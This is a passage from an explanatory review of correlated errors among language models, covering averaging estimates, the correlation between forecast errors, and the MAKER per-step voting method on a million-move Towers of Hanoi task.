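independent ones. Averaging 30 answers reduced the typical size of the error by a median of 1.7%. If the answers had been scattered around the truth, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%.

Different models also shared these errors. Their average errors on each question had a mean correlation of 0.827 across the 105 pairs of models. A few questions with extremely large or small answers inflated this figure, and methods less sensitive to extremes gave 0.64 to 0.67. All the models also tended to pull their estimates towards about a million. With that trend removed, the correlations were 0.60 to 0.69. Unlike in Kim and colleagues' results, the correlations were not clearly higher within a family of models.

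Difficulty alone can explain why models make large errors on the same questions, but not why those errors go in the same direction. A wrong answer key can explain both. Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 5.5% of the key's answers as possibly wrong, and removing those questions changed the average error across models by only 5.3%. They conclude that wrong keys were not the main source. This is reasonable, although measuring the change in the correlation between models' errors would test it more directly. Other possible causes include similar training text and misleading features of the questions.

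Combining five models of similar accuracy reduced error by 6.6% relative to teams of copies of each one. No combination significantly beat a team of copies of the most accurate model. Letting models see and discuss one another's answers reduced disagreement by 93% but left the shared error almost unchanged. All the models had 72 billion parameters or fewer and answered without extended reasoning, so the figures may not apply to leading models.

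### Forecasts that share an outcome

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, reports a similar correlation for forecasts. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Spiro defined the error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The models' errors had a mean correlation of 0.77, which Spiro takes to mean that the models act as "a single oracle with noise".

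Most of that correlation could come from the definition of error, because both models' errors contain the same outcome. Suppose two forecasters choose probabilities at random, without regard to each other or to the question, with a standard deviation of 0.2. If half the questions resolve as yes, the variance of the outcome is 0.25, and the correlation between their errors is

0.25 / (0.25 + 0.2²) = 0.86

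So a correlation of 0.77 is not, on its own, evidence that the models forecast alike. A better test would correlate the forecasts separately for questions that resolved yes and questions that resolved no. Spiro compares 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, but that comparison is fair only if the human figures use the same definition of error and similar questions.

Some of the models may have seen the outcomes during training, but when Spiro removed the 27% of questions on which all three were confident and correct, the correlation hardly changed, at 0.78. The average errors are better evidence of a shared tendency, since all three models overestimated the chance of yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points.

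### Voting on every step of a long task

Very long tasks can become possible when errors are independent between attempts. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested their system, MAKER, on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. A model that makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time has essentially no chance of completing them all without an error.

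MAKER asks for each move in a separate prompt that contains only the strategy, the previous move and the current position. This avoids the load effect of a long history, and the error rate per move stayed about the same as the researchers added disks. The system then samples answers for that move until one is k votes ahead of every other. If each vote is right with probability p, independently, and all wrong votes go to the same alternative, the right answer wins with probability

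1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

The chance of getting all s moves right is the chance that voting gets a single move right, raised to the power s. For the 20-disk puzzle with p = 0.999, the chance of getting every move right is 35% if the winning answer must lead by two votes and 99.9% if it must lead by three.

The total computation grows only slightly faster than the number of moves. At this accuracy, each extra vote in the required lead reduces the error rate per move by a factor of about 1,000, so a task 1,000 times as long needs a lead of only one more vote. In general, for a task of s moves, the required lead is proportional to ln s and the total computation to s ln s. Voting on longer sequences of moves would take far more computation, for the same reason that retrying a whole task takes more than retrying each part.

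The formula requires votes on the same move to be independent, and it assumes the same p for every move. An average accuracy of 99.9% could instead mean that the model is always wrong on 0.1% of moves and always right on the rest. The system would then get about 1,050 moves wrong, however many votes it took. Voting lowers accuracy on any move where p is below one half. If p is 0.4, the right answer wins 23% of the time when a lead of three votes is required, and under 2% of the time when a lead of ten is required.

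Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 mini twice on 10,000 sampled moves, and it got none of them wrong both times. This was encouraging, but the true rate of repeated failures could still be as high as 3 in 10,000 at 95% confidence, which would mean more than 300 moves in the whole puzzle.

The full run made every move correctly with a lead of three votes, but its errors were not fully independent. If they had been, the first two votes would be expected to both be wrong on at most one or two moves. The researchers found many more such moves when they counted very long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. The error rate was around 0.1% for short answers but about 10% for those longer than roughly 700 tokens. MAKER therefore discarded any answer that was too long or in the wrong format and sampled again. This removed some of the repeated errors, but one move still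 took 18 rounds.

The puzzle suits this method unusually well because the moves are all alike and the prompt supplies a correct strategy. For less uniform tasks, Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between votes, so that an error caused by one wording is less likely to recur. Rewording would not help when the model misunderstands a step however it is phrased.
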